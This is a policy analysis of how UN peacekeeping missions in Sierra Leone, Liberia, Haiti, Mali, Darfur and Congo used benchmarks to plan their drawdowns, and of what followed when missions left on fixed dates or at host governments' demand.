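Caplan and colleagues say that the UN peacekeeping operation in Sierra Leone was the first to use benchmarks in deciding on troop cuts, in 2002. Security Council Report's *UN Transitions in a Fractured Multilateral Environment* (2023), drawing on the UN's 2010 benchmarking guide, instead says that the Security Council first asked the Secretary-General to use benchmarks in 2006 and 2007, for Liberia.

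The two accounts mostly describe different events. Annan proposed a list of benchmarks for Sierra Leone and the Council based its decisions on it, whereas for Liberia the Council asked him to produce a list. But the Council was already involved in Sierra Leone in July 2003, when it decided to monitor the "key benchmarks for drawdown" there and asked for regular reports on them. In September 2004 it wrote three benchmarks for the residual force into Resolution 1562 (United Nations, 2004), covering the security forces, state authority and the deployment of UN peacekeepers across Liberia.

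The date given for Liberia is also slightly late. A March report from the United Nations (2006) shows that the Council had asked for "specific benchmarks" and a tentative schedule in September 2005. In its 2006 resolution, the Council asked Annan to monitor progress against the list he had since produced. Sierra Leone was thus the first mission to use benchmarks for its drawdown, and Liberia seems to have been the first for which the Council asked for them in advance. The practice then spread, and by April 2014 seven of the UN's 17 peacekeeping operations had benchmarks, though Caplan and colleagues note that not all used them to manage a departure.

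### Liberia: three phases and twelve years

Liberia's war ended in August 2003, when President Charles Taylor, a former rebel leader who had also supported the RUF, went into exile. The Council authorised a mission of up to 15,000 troops. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf won the presidential election in late 2005, and serious planning for the drawdown began the next year.

In September 2006 the Council endorsed a gradual "consolidation, drawdown and withdrawal" in Resolution 1712, which a United Nations press release reproduces. The mission would keep most of its troops during consolidation while the new government established itself, then reduce them in stages and finally leave. The broad benchmarks for the first phase included restructuring the security forces, reintegrating former fighters, extending state authority and encouraging political and ethnic reconciliation, which in particular has no obvious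 end point.

The Council asked for a more detailed plan in 2007, and an assessment team went to Liberia to prepare one. The resulting August report from the United Nations (2007) separated core benchmarks from contextual ones. Troop cuts were to depend on the core benchmarks, which concerned security and included basic training for 3,500 police officers and two working battalions in a new army. The contextual benchmarks covered wider conditions for stability, such as economic recovery and the rule of law, over which the mission had less influence. UN News' *Drawdown of peacekeepers in Liberia to be based on security benchmarks* (2007) reported that Alan Doss, the head of the mission, assured civil society leaders in August that withdrawal would follow regular security assessments and measurable benchmarks.

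This distinction meant the mission could shrink even though Liberia remained very poor. But the mission did not control all the core benchmarks. The United States was responsible for training the new army, and Liberia's government had to fund the police once they were trained.

The mission in Liberia was down to about 8,000 troops by mid-2010 and kept most of them through the October 2011 election. In 2012 the Council approved a further cut of about 4,200 troops in three phases, to finish by July 2015. Ebola reached Liberia in 2014 and killed more than 4,800 people there. The Council postponed the last phase and resumed the cuts in April 2015, as the epidemic was ending.

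The epidemic also tested the new security forces' conduct, which training figures did not measure. In August 2014, soldiers enforcing a quarantine in West Point, a poor district of the capital, fired on a crowd, and a teenage boy died of his wounds. No benchmark had covered an epidemic, but the Council could pause the drawdown because the mission was still in the country and the government was willing to let it stay.

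In December 2014, before the epidemic was over, the Council set a date for Liberia to take full responsibility for its own security. PeaceWomen's *Thirtieth progress report of the Secretary-General on the United Nations Mission in Liberia* (2015) summarises preparations for the handover. It took place on schedule on 30 June 2016, by which time the UN had reduced the mission's ceiling to 1,240 military personnel. As in Sierra Leone, the national forces took charge while some peacekeepers remained.

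Six months later the Council extended the mission for a final 15 months, with no more than 434 soldiers, to keep it in place for the 2017 election. France, Russia and the United Kingdom abstained. George Weah won that election and succeeded Johnson Sirleaf in January 2018, in Liberia's first transfer of power between elected presidents in more than seventy years. The mission closed on 30 March. It had cost about $7.5 billion over fourteen and a half years.

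Much less money was available for the remaining work. At the Council's request, the UN had written a peacebuilding plan that divided this work among its agencies, West African governments and the World Bank. The plan needed $130 million for its first two years, about a quarter of what the mission had spent in an average year. Security Council Report found that most of the $130 million never arrived. The UN had set up the trust fund only after donors had allocated their aid for Liberia.

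### How much the benchmarks caused

Benchmarks seem to have affected the timing of the withdrawal from Sierra Leone. A UN budget report attributes the decision to stay past 2004 to the limited capacity of the police and army, which the key benchmark was supposed to measure. Counting officers also exposed a recruitment problem while there was still time to expand the training school. If the Security Council had relied on ordinary security reports, it might have kept the mission there just as long, but it would have had less reason to notice that the police needed another year.

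The peace is much harder to credit to the benchmarks, because the RUF was already beaten when the troop cuts began. Its party won no seats in the 2002 election. When its founder, Foday Sankoh, died in custody in July 2003, the UN put its troops on alert, but there was no major public reaction. In Angola and Cambodia, by contrast, the side that lost the election still had an army.

British support continued throughout the drawdown. Britain led the team that trained Sierra Leone's army, and in February 2003, a month after former soldiers raided an armoury in Freetown, about 300 British troops arrived for joint exercises. Britain also had an "over-the-horizon" arrangement with the UN to back up the mission from outside the country. So when the peacekeepers left, the government still had a foreign ally that had already fought for it. Liberia had American help with its army and, until 2017, UN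 troops across the border in Côte d'Ivoire.

Events in the region also helped. Taylor's exile removed the main outside threat to Sierra Leone, and the deployment of UN troops in Liberia made the border safer. Progress in Liberia was one of the benchmarks for the mission's withdrawal from Sierra Leone, but the mission contributed only a little to that progress, mainly by helping the first West African battalion deploy to Liberia in August 2003.

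Both governments wanted an orderly departure. Kabbah asked for a phased withdrawal, whereas Chad's government insisted on an early exit in 2010. The Council was also patient. Its key decisions on the Sierra Leone drawdown were unanimous, and more than twelve years passed between its first request for Liberian benchmarks and the closure of that mission. Benchmarks could influence the withdrawal date in these two countries because nobody with the power to force an early exit insisted on one. It is impossible to say how much each advantage contributed, because there are only two cases and they shared so many.

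Withdrawing in steps may deserve more credit than the benchmarks themselves. A small cut in a quiet district gave some indication of how the national forces would cope, and the mission could send its reserve if they failed. The UN could have done this without a formal list of conditions. Withdrawing in steps offered less protection towards the end, when the mission was leaving the most dangerous areas and its reserve was shrinking. Once the contributing countries had taken their battalions home, the UN would have had to find new ones to reverse a mistake.

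## Haiti: 46 indicators and a date that did not move

The Security Council closed its mission in Haiti on the planned date, with about a third of the indicators on track. It had set far fewer conditions in Sierra Leone, but kept peacekeepers there for another year when the police were not ready.

UN peacekeepers arrived in 2004, after President Jean-Bertrand Aristide left the country during an armed revolt. They had no peace agreement between armies to supervise. They mostly supported a weak police force against gangs and helped with elections, and neither task has an obvious end.

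The Council first asked for benchmarks in October 2007, according to a study by the International Peace Institute (2018), a research organisation in New York. After the earthquake of January 2010, it sent more troops instead. A 2013 plan called for at least 15,000 police officers by 2016 and for "functional" oversight bodies, but did not define "functional". A disputed election in 2015 and a hurricane in 2016 caused further delays, and staff came to doubt that the mission would ever close, though they kept drafting plans for its closure. One interviewee told the institute that a draft copied Timor-Leste's plan, including the font. Headquarters never used the mission's final version and relied on a report by a team it had sent to Haiti in February 2017.

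### An end state to fit two years

On 13 April 2017, in Resolution 2350, the Security Council gave the existing mission six months to leave. Its replacement, the UN Mission for Justice Support in Haiti (MINUJUSTH), began work on 16 October. The new mission did not replace the old one's soldiers, who numbered up to 2,370. It had up to 1,275 police and a civilian staff who worked on courts, prisons and human rights. The Council also asked for a two-year exit strategy with benchmarks, so planners had to describe an end state that Haiti could reach by October 2019.

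In *Pivoting from Crisis to Development*, Forti and Connolly (2019) distinguish between planning a departure around an end state, so that progress on the benchmarks determines the timetable, and planning it around an end date, so that the timetable determines how ambitious the benchmarks can be. They attribute Haiti's two-year limit partly to a compromise among Council members, and calculate that the mission had to spend 12 of its 24 months starting up and closing down. According to Security Council Report, the Trump administration was pressing for exit strategies at the time. A week before the vote, its ambassador, Nikki Haley, told the Council that peacekeeping needed to show its value.

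Secretary-General António Guterres sent the Security Council his benchmarks in a March report (United Nations, 2018). The UN still had to agree on a timeline and indicators with Haiti's government, according to the *April 2018 Monthly Forecast* (Security Council Report, 2018). A June report listed all 11 benchmarks and 46 indicators, with deadlines in April or October 2019 (United Nations, 2018).

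### Outputs and outcomes in the table

Some of the indicators measured outputs and others measured outcomes, and the six below include three of each. The final values come from the mission's last report, which the United Nations (2019) published in October.

| Indicator | Kind | Starting value | Target | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Number of police officers per 1,000 citizens" | Output | 1.36 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
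| "Number of new case files processed in real time" by the capital's prosecutors | Output | 695 in a year | 800 | 1,382 in 23 months |
| "Number of courts of first instance inspected" | Output | 9 of 18 | 18 | 18 |
| "Number of gang-related incidents" in three districts of the capital | Outcome | 24 in 2017 | 18 or fewer | 50 by mid-September 2019 |
| "Number of victims of intentional homicide per 100,000 citizens" | Outcome | 9.9 | 9.3 or fewer | 8.25, on doubtful data |
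| Share of the population satisfied with police work against crime | Outcome | 88 percent | 88 percent | No survey |

Even the output figures were easy to misread. The prosecutors seem to have far exceeded their target of 800 case files, but their total covered 23 months, whereas the baseline covered one year. Their yearly rate was about 720, only slightly better than before.

Six of the 46 targets were no higher than their starting values. For example, Haiti's human rights ombudsperson had to comply with international standards and was already doing so in 2017. Civil society groups had to submit two reports to international human rights bodies, and they had submitted four in 2016. Maintaining existing conditions can be a sensible aim in a fragile country, and preventing regression was one of the UN's stated purposes. But Haiti reached five of these six targets, and those five probably account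 for a third of the indicators on track at the end. The sixth was public satisfaction with the police, which the mission never measured.

A percentage can also worsen while conditions improve. The table set a target for the share of detainees in the capital's main prison who had waited more than two years for trial. That share rose from 62.2 to 63.7 percent even though the number of such detainees fell from 2,256 to 2,078, because the prison had released other inmates faster.

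### More police and more gang violence

In April 2018 Haiti had 15,198 police officers, so it had reached the 2013 plan's target of 15,000, though well after the 2016 deadline. Between late 2017 and August 2019, 2,370 recruits in three classes finished training and joined the force. By the end, all 13 of the force's specialised public-order units could work without UN support, up from six.

Over the same period the country became more dangerous. By mid-September 2019 the three districts had recorded more than twice as many gang incidents as in all of 2017. Attackers killed 34 police officers in the first nine months of 2019, compared with 17 in all of 2018.

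Counts of recruits and graduates do not measure whether officers are armed and paid. In July the United Nations (2019) reported that officers who had graduated the previous September were working without personal firearms and waiting for their salaries. After two years, the police development plan had received 7.3 percent of its expected funding. The force never reached the newer target of 1.45 officers per 1,000 people, partly because of deaths, dismissals and resignations. Reaching it would have taken about 1,400 more officers, who would have faced the same shortages.

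Such counts also don't measure what officers do. In November 2018, gangs killed at least 26 people in La Saline, a poor district of the capital. UN investigators concluded that the police knew about the attack from the start and did not intervene. Witnesses saw three officers with the attackers. A larger force can't make people safer in a place like La Saline if some of its members help the gangs.

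### Why missions count outputs

Outputs are easy to count, and they also let a mission show its own contribution. In Haiti, for example, UN advisers helped train the police recruits. Outputs also appear soon enough to include in the next report, and in Haiti reports were due every 90 days. Trust in the police may take years to change, so a two-year mission may close before the change appears.

A survey of public satisfaction needs a representative sample, trained interviewers, safe access to gang-controlled districts, and the same questions each time. The Haitian survey's starting value of 88 percent came from a 2013 poll about trust in the police, but the new indicator concerned satisfaction with police work against crime. A dashboard MINUJUSTH published in July 2018 listed the survey as pending. A month before the mission closed, the UN was still looking for a consultant to train people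 to conduct it.

The survey was one indicator under a benchmark on public trust in the police and courts. Another counted women and young people at risk who cooperated with police and community projects. The mission reported 7,216 against a target of 500, which was strong evidence of participation, but it had no direct evidence of trust.

Drawdown can weaken the evidence just when the Council needs it to decide whether the mission should leave. The police already collect crime statistics, but someone has to check them. Guterres warned in June 2018 that the new mission had fewer people to do this than the old one, and so might miss incidents. In August and September 2019, the recorded number of homicide victims suddenly fell from 22 a week to eight. The UN had never seen such a fall and suspected a change in how the police gathered the data. The homicide indicator met its target only if those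 weeks were taken at face value.

Even a real fall in homicides might come from a truce between gangs rather than from better policing. Outputs are still useful for managing a programme, as Sierra Leone's recount of its police showed, but they are misleading when the Council takes them as evidence that a country is safe.

Richard Caplan, an Oxford professor of international relations, makes a broader version of this criticism in *Measuring Peace* (2019). He argues that governments and peacebuilding organisations rarely try to establish how robust the peace they support is, or how much they contributed to it. Better assessments would start from what a stable peace requires in the particular country, which takes knowledge of its history, culture and conflicts. On this view, a standard set of indicators is not enough on its own. In Haiti, a better assessment would have required finding out who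 armed the gangs and which politicians used them, neither of which the 46 indicators covered.

In August 2018, two months after publishing the Haitian table, the UN began to introduce the Comprehensive Planning and Performance Assessment System in its peacekeeping operations. Under this system, a mission sets out how its activities should lead to outputs, and how those outputs should change the behaviour of other people and institutions. Staff choose indicators for each step, review the results regularly and adjust their plans. This makes it harder to present a training course as a success in itself, although staff still assess their own mission.

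### Closing on schedule

In April 2019 the Council extended the mission for a final six months. UN Peacekeeping said the extension was going ahead "as scheduled". On 25 June the Council created a political office to take over in October. Two weeks later, Guterres told members that Haiti would probably miss most of the 46 targets. He said repeated political crises had blocked new laws, and he was particularly concerned about weak oversight of judges and police.

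Haiti had been without a confirmed government since its prime minister resigned in March. Parliament did not debate the new criminal code, pass an electoral law or adopt a budget. The October report gave these final results:

| Status | July 2019 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| On track, including targets already met | 13 | 15 |
| In difficulty but improving | 6 | 13 |
| In difficulty and stagnating | 6 | 0 |
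| In difficulty and getting worse | 8 | 0 |
| No progress or not on track | 13 | 17 |
| No update expected | 0 | 1 |

The mission closed on 15 October. According to a United Nations budget report, the mission's plans had included a desired end state, but because of the unrest it prioritized work it could finish in time and its own closure.

According to Forti and Connolly, diplomats had criticised the benchmarks from early on as "vague, difficult to measure, and unrealistic", but the Council reluctantly accepted them to keep to its schedule. Adding indicators made the benchmarks less vague but still left room for interpretation. In July 2018, before the first annual evaluation was complete, the mission's dashboard showed the police development plan as 43 percent implemented, exactly the target. By October 2019 the figure was 34.5 percent, and the police had finished only 2 of the plan's 133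 actions.

Another criticism was that the benchmarks focused too heavily on justice institutions. Ten of the 11 concerned police, courts, prisons, corruption or human rights, and the last concerned a permanent electoral council. None covered jobs or whether the president and parliament could work together, although political deadlock stopped progress on much of the list. The UN wrote broader benchmarks for the new political office. The first concerned cooperation among Haiti's political and economic leaders, and two others covered employment and basic services.

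UN staff had defended the table in the June 2018 report as a guide to priorities that would focus a small mission on achievable tasks and give UN agencies a common plan to continue after it left. There is some evidence that this worked. The mission redirected its community projects towards the benchmarks, and the courts, with its support, reduced the number of people awaiting trial in the capital's main prison from 3,750 to 2,864. But the table's other purpose, according to the same report, was to track developments that would "condition the end of peacekeeping in Haiti". It failed in that role because the date stayed the same whatever the results.

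The UN envoy, Helen La Lime, had a better argument for leaving. In July 2019 she told the Council that Haiti's problems were political and unrelated to peacekeeping, so a political office was appropriate (Security Council Report, 2019). UN police could not pass a criminal code or confirm a prime minister. Her argument is weaker for the gang violence, which was getting worse and which Haiti's police lacked the equipment to contain.

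### After the peacekeepers left

The political office opened the next day. In January 2020 most legislators' terms expired without an election, and President Jovenel Moïse ruled by decree until gunmen assassinated him in July 2021. Gangs expanded across the capital. In early 2024 they attacked prisons and the airport and forced Prime Minister Ariel Henry to resign. A Kenyan-led police mission began to arrive that June but never reached its planned 2,500 personnel. The UN human rights office counted more than 5,600 killings in gang violence in 2024, and by mid-2025 UN officials estimated that gangs controlled about 90 percent of the capital.

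On 30 September 2025 the Security Council authorised a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people, with supplies from a new UN support office. Its initial term ran to October 2026, seven years after the last peacekeeping operation closed.

This decline began before the mission closed. The political crisis began in July 2018, and the La Saline killings and the rise in gang incidents happened while UN police were still in the country. By the end, the mission was also doing little of the policing. Between March and mid-September 2019, Haiti's police carried out 63 of their 74 operations against gangs without its help. Extending the mission would not by itself have restored parliament, protected Moïse or stopped gun smuggling.

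The departure may still have removed some protection. The police lost the use of the UN's drones and the backup of its armed units, and Guterres warned as the mission closed that the police lacked ammunition and armoured vehicles. After an earlier peacekeeping operation left Haiti in March 2000, the police had quickly become less capable and less impartial, and Guterres cited that experience in 2017 as a reason not to withdraw completely.

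Keeping the mission for another year might have allowed time to equip the police, but only if donors had paid for the equipment. The 2025 force's ceiling is more than four times the justice mission's police strength, which suggests that a mission of the old size would not have been enough once the gangs had grown.

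## Mali, Sudan and Congo: host governments that asked missions to leave

In Haiti the Security Council chose the closing date itself and kept to it. In June 2023, while the Council was negotiating the renewal of its mission in Mali, the government told the peacekeepers to leave. Two weeks later all fifteen members voted to end the mission.

### Why a weak government has a strong hand

Governments usually accept peacekeepers because they cannot control their own territory, but they still issue visas, clear flights and let fuel and spare parts through customs. A mission whose camps are hundreds of kilometres apart cannot work for long without this cooperation. If it stayed against the government's will, it might have to fight the army of the country it came to help, which few of the states that contribute troops to the UN would accept.

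A host government's objection is more a practical obstacle than a legal one. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can authorise force in a country whose government objects. In August 2006 it authorised a UN force for Darfur, in western Sudan, and invited Sudan's government to consent. Sudan refused, and the force never deployed. The following year Sudan accepted a joint mission of the UN and the African Union.

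Eritrea forced out its UN mission in 2008 by cutting off the mission's fuel supply. *UN Transitions* (Day 2020), a study for the United Nations University, reports that Chad had not fully met any of the exit benchmarks when its mission left at the government's demand in 2010.

A host government can more easily insist that a mission leave if someone else will send it soldiers. *Recommandations pour l'avenir du maintien de la paix* (Chen, 2026) describes how host governments have gradually turned to regional forces, ad hoc coalitions and private military companies. Mali's rulers hired the Russian company Wagner Group, and Congo invited an East African force in 2022. Security Council Report finds that leaders of host countries can also exploit divisions among the great powers, and that some Council members increasingly argue the host government's case.

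### Mali: six months to leave

UN peacekeepers went to Mali in 2013, after French troops had driven jihadist groups out of the northern towns. Their job was to help the state return to the north, and later to support a 2015 peace agreement between the government and northern rebels. Soldiers seized power in 2020 and again in 2021. Relations with the UN worsened as the new rulers brought in Wagner and restricted the mission's flights.

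On 16 June 2023, Mali's foreign minister, Abdoulaye Diop, gave the government's reasons for asking the UN mission to leave. His main argument, according to the UN Security Council's meeting record, *The situation in Mali* (2023), was that the mission had failed. He said Mali had been safer in 2013 than it was after ten years of peacekeeping, and that violence had spread from the north to the centre. Diop accepted that UN peacekeeping doctrine did not include fighting terrorists, but said Mali had repeatedly asked for a more forceful mission and that none of the options in a recent UN review would provide one. He added that the state had the main responsibility for defending its people and that its own army was now doing so.

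Diop also accused the mission of becoming "part of the problem". The UN human rights office had reported in May that Malian troops and foreign personnel killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in March 2022. Diop said that the army had killed 203 terrorist fighters there, that residents had travelled to the capital to contradict the report, and that the office's use of satellite images was espionage. Mali also objected that France, which it accused of aggression, was drafting the Council's resolution on the mission.

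Some of the Malian government's complaints are hard to dispute. Violence had grown and spread while the mission was there, and a force designed to support a peace agreement was poorly suited to dealing with jihadists who had not signed it. The complaint about human rights reporting is weaker, because a government accused of a massacre has an obvious interest in removing the investigators.

On the same day, the head of the mission, El-Ghassim Wane, told the Council that renewal was essential for the region's stability, according to the United Nations' *Amid Endless Violence, Stabilization Mission in Mali Essential for Region's Stability*. Security Council Report's *August 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) says Diop's demand surprised most members. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, says most observers had expected Mali to keep the mission because it put troops in the towns and brought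 resources that the government seemed unable to forgo.

Mali confirmed its demand in writing five days later. *Letter dated 21 June 2023 from the Permanent Representative of Mali* (Konfourou, 2023) offered cooperation and asked for a resolution dealing only with the logistics of withdrawal. The mandate was due to expire on 30 June, and if the Council had done nothing, the mission would have lost its authority with about 15,000 people still in the country. Council members could therefore bargain only over how long the departure would take.

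The Security Council's resolution of 30 June 2023 ended the UN mission's mandate in Mali that day and set 31 December as the target for withdrawing everyone. The vote was unanimous, but several members explained their votes with evident reluctance. Brazil had hoped for a renewal, Switzerland said six months was too short for a responsible withdrawal on this scale, and Britain regretted that the mission would stop protecting civilians from October. The Council's president for the month, from the United Arab Emirates, said the vote was unanimous because keeping peacekeepers in a country without its consent was untenable (United Nations, *The Situation in Mali*, 2023).

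Security Council members had considered giving the UN until 30 September to say who would take over the mission's work, but they brought the deadline forward to 15 August under pressure from Mali, according to Security Council Report (2023). In the resulting plan, set out in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 18 August 2023 from the Secretary-General* (2023), António Guterres admitted that the timetable was too short for the UN to hand over some tasks at all. He proposed that UN agencies and the regional political office take on others, but Mali had not agreed. UN officials called the process a "transfer" of tasks because they had not had time to plan a normal transition.

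Wane told the United Nations in August that the mission had to send home 12,947 soldiers and police, move about 5,500 shipping containers and almost 4,000 vehicles, and close 12 camps by the end of the year. Niger was a main route out, but soldiers had overthrown its government in July.

Under the 2015 agreement, the army and the northern groups had kept an uneasy ceasefire, but both wanted the areas where the UN had its bases. From August they fought over the bases as the UN left them. JNIM, a jihadist group linked to al-Qaeda, blockaded the Timbuktu region to oppose the army's return. On 2 October the army began an offensive towards Kidal, the main rebel town, while three UN bases in the region were still open.

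According to Security Council Report, the Malian authorities stopped UN convoys from travelling north to collect equipment from 24 September, citing the danger on the roads. On 19 October gunfire hit a UN aircraft landing at Tessalit, and the peacekeepers left that base two days later, after destroying vehicles, generators and ammunition. They left Kidal on 31 October in a column of more than 140 vehicles. They could not check the road from the air because Mali had banned UN surveillance flights. The column took eight days to cover 350 kilometres, and roadside bombs injured 37 peacekeepers.

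The mission met its withdrawal deadline at the end of December 2023. The army and Wagner had taken Kidal in mid-November, which the government saw as a vindication because rebels had held the town for most of the previous decade. In January 2024 the government formally ended the peace agreement, and the war continued. Rebels and jihadists killed dozens of Malian and Russian fighters near the Algerian border that July, and in September JNIM attacked a police school and the airport in the capital, Bamako. From September 2025 JNIM attacked fuel convoys on the roads to the city, causing a shortage that closed schools nationwide for two weeks. The military leader, Assimi Goïta, had meanwhile postponed elections and taken a renewable five-year term.

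The UN's departure does not account for all of this. JNIM was gaining ground well before 2023, and the peacekeepers had neither the mandate nor the helicopters to keep Mali's highways open. The departure is much more closely linked to the fighting in the north, where the mission had helped to monitor the ceasefire and the sides went back to war over its bases as it withdrew. A slower handover, agreed with both sides, might at least have settled who would move into each camp.

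### Darfur: conditions that became indicators

Mali's government left no time for exit benchmarks. The mission in Darfur had a full set, and the UN and the African Union changed the purpose of those benchmarks in 2019.

The joint mission arrived in Darfur in early 2008, five years into a war in which Sudan's government and its militias killed and expelled civilians on a huge scale. President Omar al-Bashir opposed it throughout. A strategic review in 2018 found that the mission could not deal with Darfur's security problems and recommended that it finish in June 2020. The Council took note of the date, but said in the same resolution that the drawdown would depend on progress against benchmarks and on conditions on the ground, and would be "gradual, phased, flexible and reversible". The benchmarks written that year included the protection of civilians, human rights monitoring and access for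 aid workers.

The mission in Darfur had an end date and an end state, but no rule for choosing between them. Day interviewed Council members, some of whom considered the June 2020 date fixed, while others thought the benchmarks had to be met first. Most of the experts he spoke to wrongly believed that the Council had set a firm deadline. Many also thought that cost and frustration with the mission explained the planned exit better than any improvement in Darfur, where about two million people were still displaced.

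In April 2019 the army removed Bashir. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was deputy head of the new military council. He commanded the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that had grown out of the Darfur militias. In May the council ordered the mission to hand its bases to the RSF, and the UN suspended the handovers.

A joint assessment by the UN and the African Union that month described the new dangers but kept the June 2020 date. It also shortened the list of benchmarks and renamed them "long-term progress indicators". These covered the political process, institution building and long-term support for stability, and no longer explicitly mentioned the protection of civilians. Day points out that the indicators were meant to outlast the mission, so they could not be conditions for its departure. Nothing had changed in Darfur to justify this. The new label resolved the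 contradiction between the benchmarks and the date in favour of the date.

The change had some merit, because some of the goals would take decades, and calling them long-term indicators was more honest than still calling them conditions while planning to leave without them. But protecting civilians differs from the other goals, because people can die in the months after patrols stop. Dropping it as an explicit measure left the Council with no agreed test for the most immediate risk.

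In June 2019 the Council paused the military drawdown without changing the final date. Germany, Britain and France wanted to slow the withdrawal, while Russia, China and Kuwait wanted to keep to the schedule. In October Sudan's new, partly civilian government asked for the mission to stay another twelve months, which Bashir would never have done. Early in 2020 it asked for a political mission covering the whole country. The Council, still divided over Darfur, compromised in June 2020 by extending the peacekeeping mission to 31 December and postponing a decision on its exit. That December it decided to close the mission when the mandate ran out.

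The successor mission was far smaller and had no troops. Its job was to support a political transition, Darfur's peace process and the government's own plan for protecting civilians. UN officials had agreed on a "light footprint" without agreeing on what the phrase meant. According to an International Peace Institute study cited by Security Council Report, the mission concentrated on the capital and got only 20 to 30 percent of the staff and resources that its plan required.

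Two weeks after the peacekeepers' mandate ended, fighting in El Geneina, the capital of West Darfur, killed more than a hundred people. Guterres later concluded that the UN should have kept early-warning and analysis staff longer in areas like West Darfur. During the drawdown, the mission and UN agencies had run joint offices in four state capitals to continue work on human rights, the rule of law and livelihoods. When the mission closed, these projects ended because nobody funded them.

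Those four towns were El Geneina, Nyala, Ed Daein and El Fasher. In October 2021 the army and the RSF overthrew the civilian government together, and in April 2023 they went to war with each other. UN experts estimated that the RSF and its allies killed between 10,000 and 15,000 people in El Geneina that year, many of them from the Masalit ethnic group. The RSF took Nyala and Ed Daein in the autumn. In November the army-led government asked the small political mission to leave as well, and the Council ended its mandate on 1 December. The RSF captured El Fasher, the peacekeepers' former headquarters, on 26 October 2025 after a siege of about eighteen months. The UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of that assault.

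A few thousand peacekeepers could not have stopped a war between Sudan's two largest armed forces. They had often failed to protect people from much weaker militias, partly because the government blocked their movements. They might have sheltered some civilians near their bases, as UN troops did in South Sudan from 2013, and they would have witnessed the violence. The original 2018 benchmarks deserve more credit than the mission. Darfur did not meet them when the mission left, and the later killings were the kind of violence they were meant to detect.

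### Congo: a demand for speed, then a halt

UN peacekeepers have been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since 1999, and for over a decade the government has disagreed with them about when their work would be complete. In 2015, the Security Council asked both to work out an exit strategy. The mission, known since 2010 as MONUSCO, proposed a gradual withdrawal tied to improvements in security, politics and human rights. In 2016, the government refused to consider anything except the threat from certain armed groups. Day reports that it also found the idea of the UN "handing over" security absurd, because in its view the state had never given that responsibility away.

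The September 2021 transition plan for the UN mission in Congo set 18 benchmarks, with indicative dates, minimum conditions and priority actions. It was drafted in consultation with women's groups and other civic organisations. The mission left the Kasai region in 2021 and Tanganyika province in 2022. It remained in North Kivu, South Kivu and Ituri, the three most violent provinces, all in the east.

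By then the M23 rebel movement had resumed fighting in North Kivu. UN experts have repeatedly reported that Rwanda supports it with troops and weapons, which Rwanda denies. Public anger turned toward the peacekeepers. In July 2022 crowds attacked UN bases in Goma and other towns, and more than 30 people died, including peacekeepers. On 30 August 2023 Congolese soldiers killed more than 50 people in Goma while suppressing a planned protest against the UN.

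On 1 September the government asked the Council to speed up the withdrawal so that it would begin by the end of the year. President Félix Tshisekedi argued at the General Assembly that month that peacekeepers had failed to end the rebellions or protect civilians in nearly 25 years, and that Congo should take charge of its own security. The government could also cite the protests as evidence that the mission was becoming a source of disorder, since people were attacking it in the street. Tshisekedi also had an electoral reason to press for withdrawal, as he was running for re-election in December.

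Some Council members replied that Congo would not meet even the minimum conditions in its own revised plan. The army was tied up in North Kivu and could not take over in Ituri, where UN sites sheltered hundreds of thousands of displaced people. The East African force had no mandate to protect civilians. Not everyone shared the anger at the mission. According to Security Council Report, displaced people living under UN protection reportedly told UN peacekeeping chief Jean-Pierre Lacroix in June 2023 that they did not want the troops to leave.

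In November 2023 the government and the mission agreed that the mission would withdraw in three phases, one for each province, and the Council endorsed the plan the next month. The mission ended its operations in South Kivu, the first province, in June 2024 and turned over its bases to Congolese authorities. But M23 had been advancing in North Kivu, and in July Congo's representative told the Council that conditions were not right for the second phase. The withdrawal stopped, and when the Council renewed the mandate in December 2024, it set no date for leaving the other two provinces.

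M23 captured Goma, where UN peacekeepers were still deployed, at the end of January 2025. UN officials put the number of dead there at nearly 3,000. In mid-February, M23 took Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, after peacekeepers had left the province. Bukavu fell with much less fighting because the Congolese army largely abandoned it. The comparison is rough, but since Goma fell even with peacekeepers present, the UN's departure from South Kivu probably did not decide who controlled the province.

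The location of UN bases determined who could find refuge. Hundreds of disarmed Congolese soldiers and police sheltered in bases in Goma, but people in Bukavu had no such bases to go to. MONUSCO (2026) credits a Uruguayan sergeant, Matias Reyes, with saving twelve badly wounded Congolese soldiers under fire, for which the UN later gave him a medal. After Goma fell, the mission needed M23's cooperation to move people and supplies around the city, although M23 had never agreed to host it.

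In December 2025 the Council extended the mandate for a year and allowed the mission to help monitor a ceasefire between the government and M23. The mission's new head, James Swan, reaffirmed its commitment to peace efforts in the east when he visited Goma the following June (MONUSCO, *Au terme de sa visite à Goma, le RSSG James Swan réaffirme*, 2026). That month the mission was also expanding in Ituri, where Bangladeshi troops set up a mobile base at Mongbwalu to protect health workers fighting an Ebola outbreak, according to MONUSCO's *Meilleurs contenus du mois de Juin 2026* (2026). Almost three years after the government demanded a faster exit, UN troops had left only one of the three provinces. The mandate runs out on 20 December 2026 unless the Council renews it again.

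### Iraq, Somalia and the length of the notice

Some requests to leave lead to orderly exits. Iraq asked in May 2024 for its political mission to close by the end of 2025, saying the country was now stable enough to manage without it. Somalia first wanted its political mission to leave within months, then agreed to a two-phase transition. The Security Council approved this plan in October 2024 and intended to complete it by 31 October 2026 (Security Council Report, *UN Peace Operations at a Crossroads*, 2026).

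| Mission | Government's request | Time allowed after the Council's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, peacekeeping | June 2023 | Six months |
| Congo, peacekeeping | September 2023 | No final date; withdrawal halted in 2024 |
| Sudan, political | November 2023 | About three months |
| Iraq, political | May 2024 | 19 months |
| Somalia, political | May 2024 | Two years |

Political missions are easier to close because they have few troops and no network of bases for armed groups to fight over. But Sudan's mission was also political, and it got the shortest notice in the table. How the government asked a mission to leave seems to have mattered as much as the type of mission. Iraq and Somalia presented the departure as a step towards normal relations with the UN, and they had reasons to stay on good terms with its development and aid agencies. Mali and Sudan were in open dispute with the missions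 they wanted to remove.

Even when a mission leaves on an orderly timetable, the host government controls what comes next. Britain was keen to test ideas for a successor in Somalia, where the government was still fighting the jihadist movement al-Shabaab, but that government did not give it the support it needed. A long notice period gives the UN time to hand over its work, but the departure still depends on a date rather than on conditions being met.

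### What a mission can do without consent

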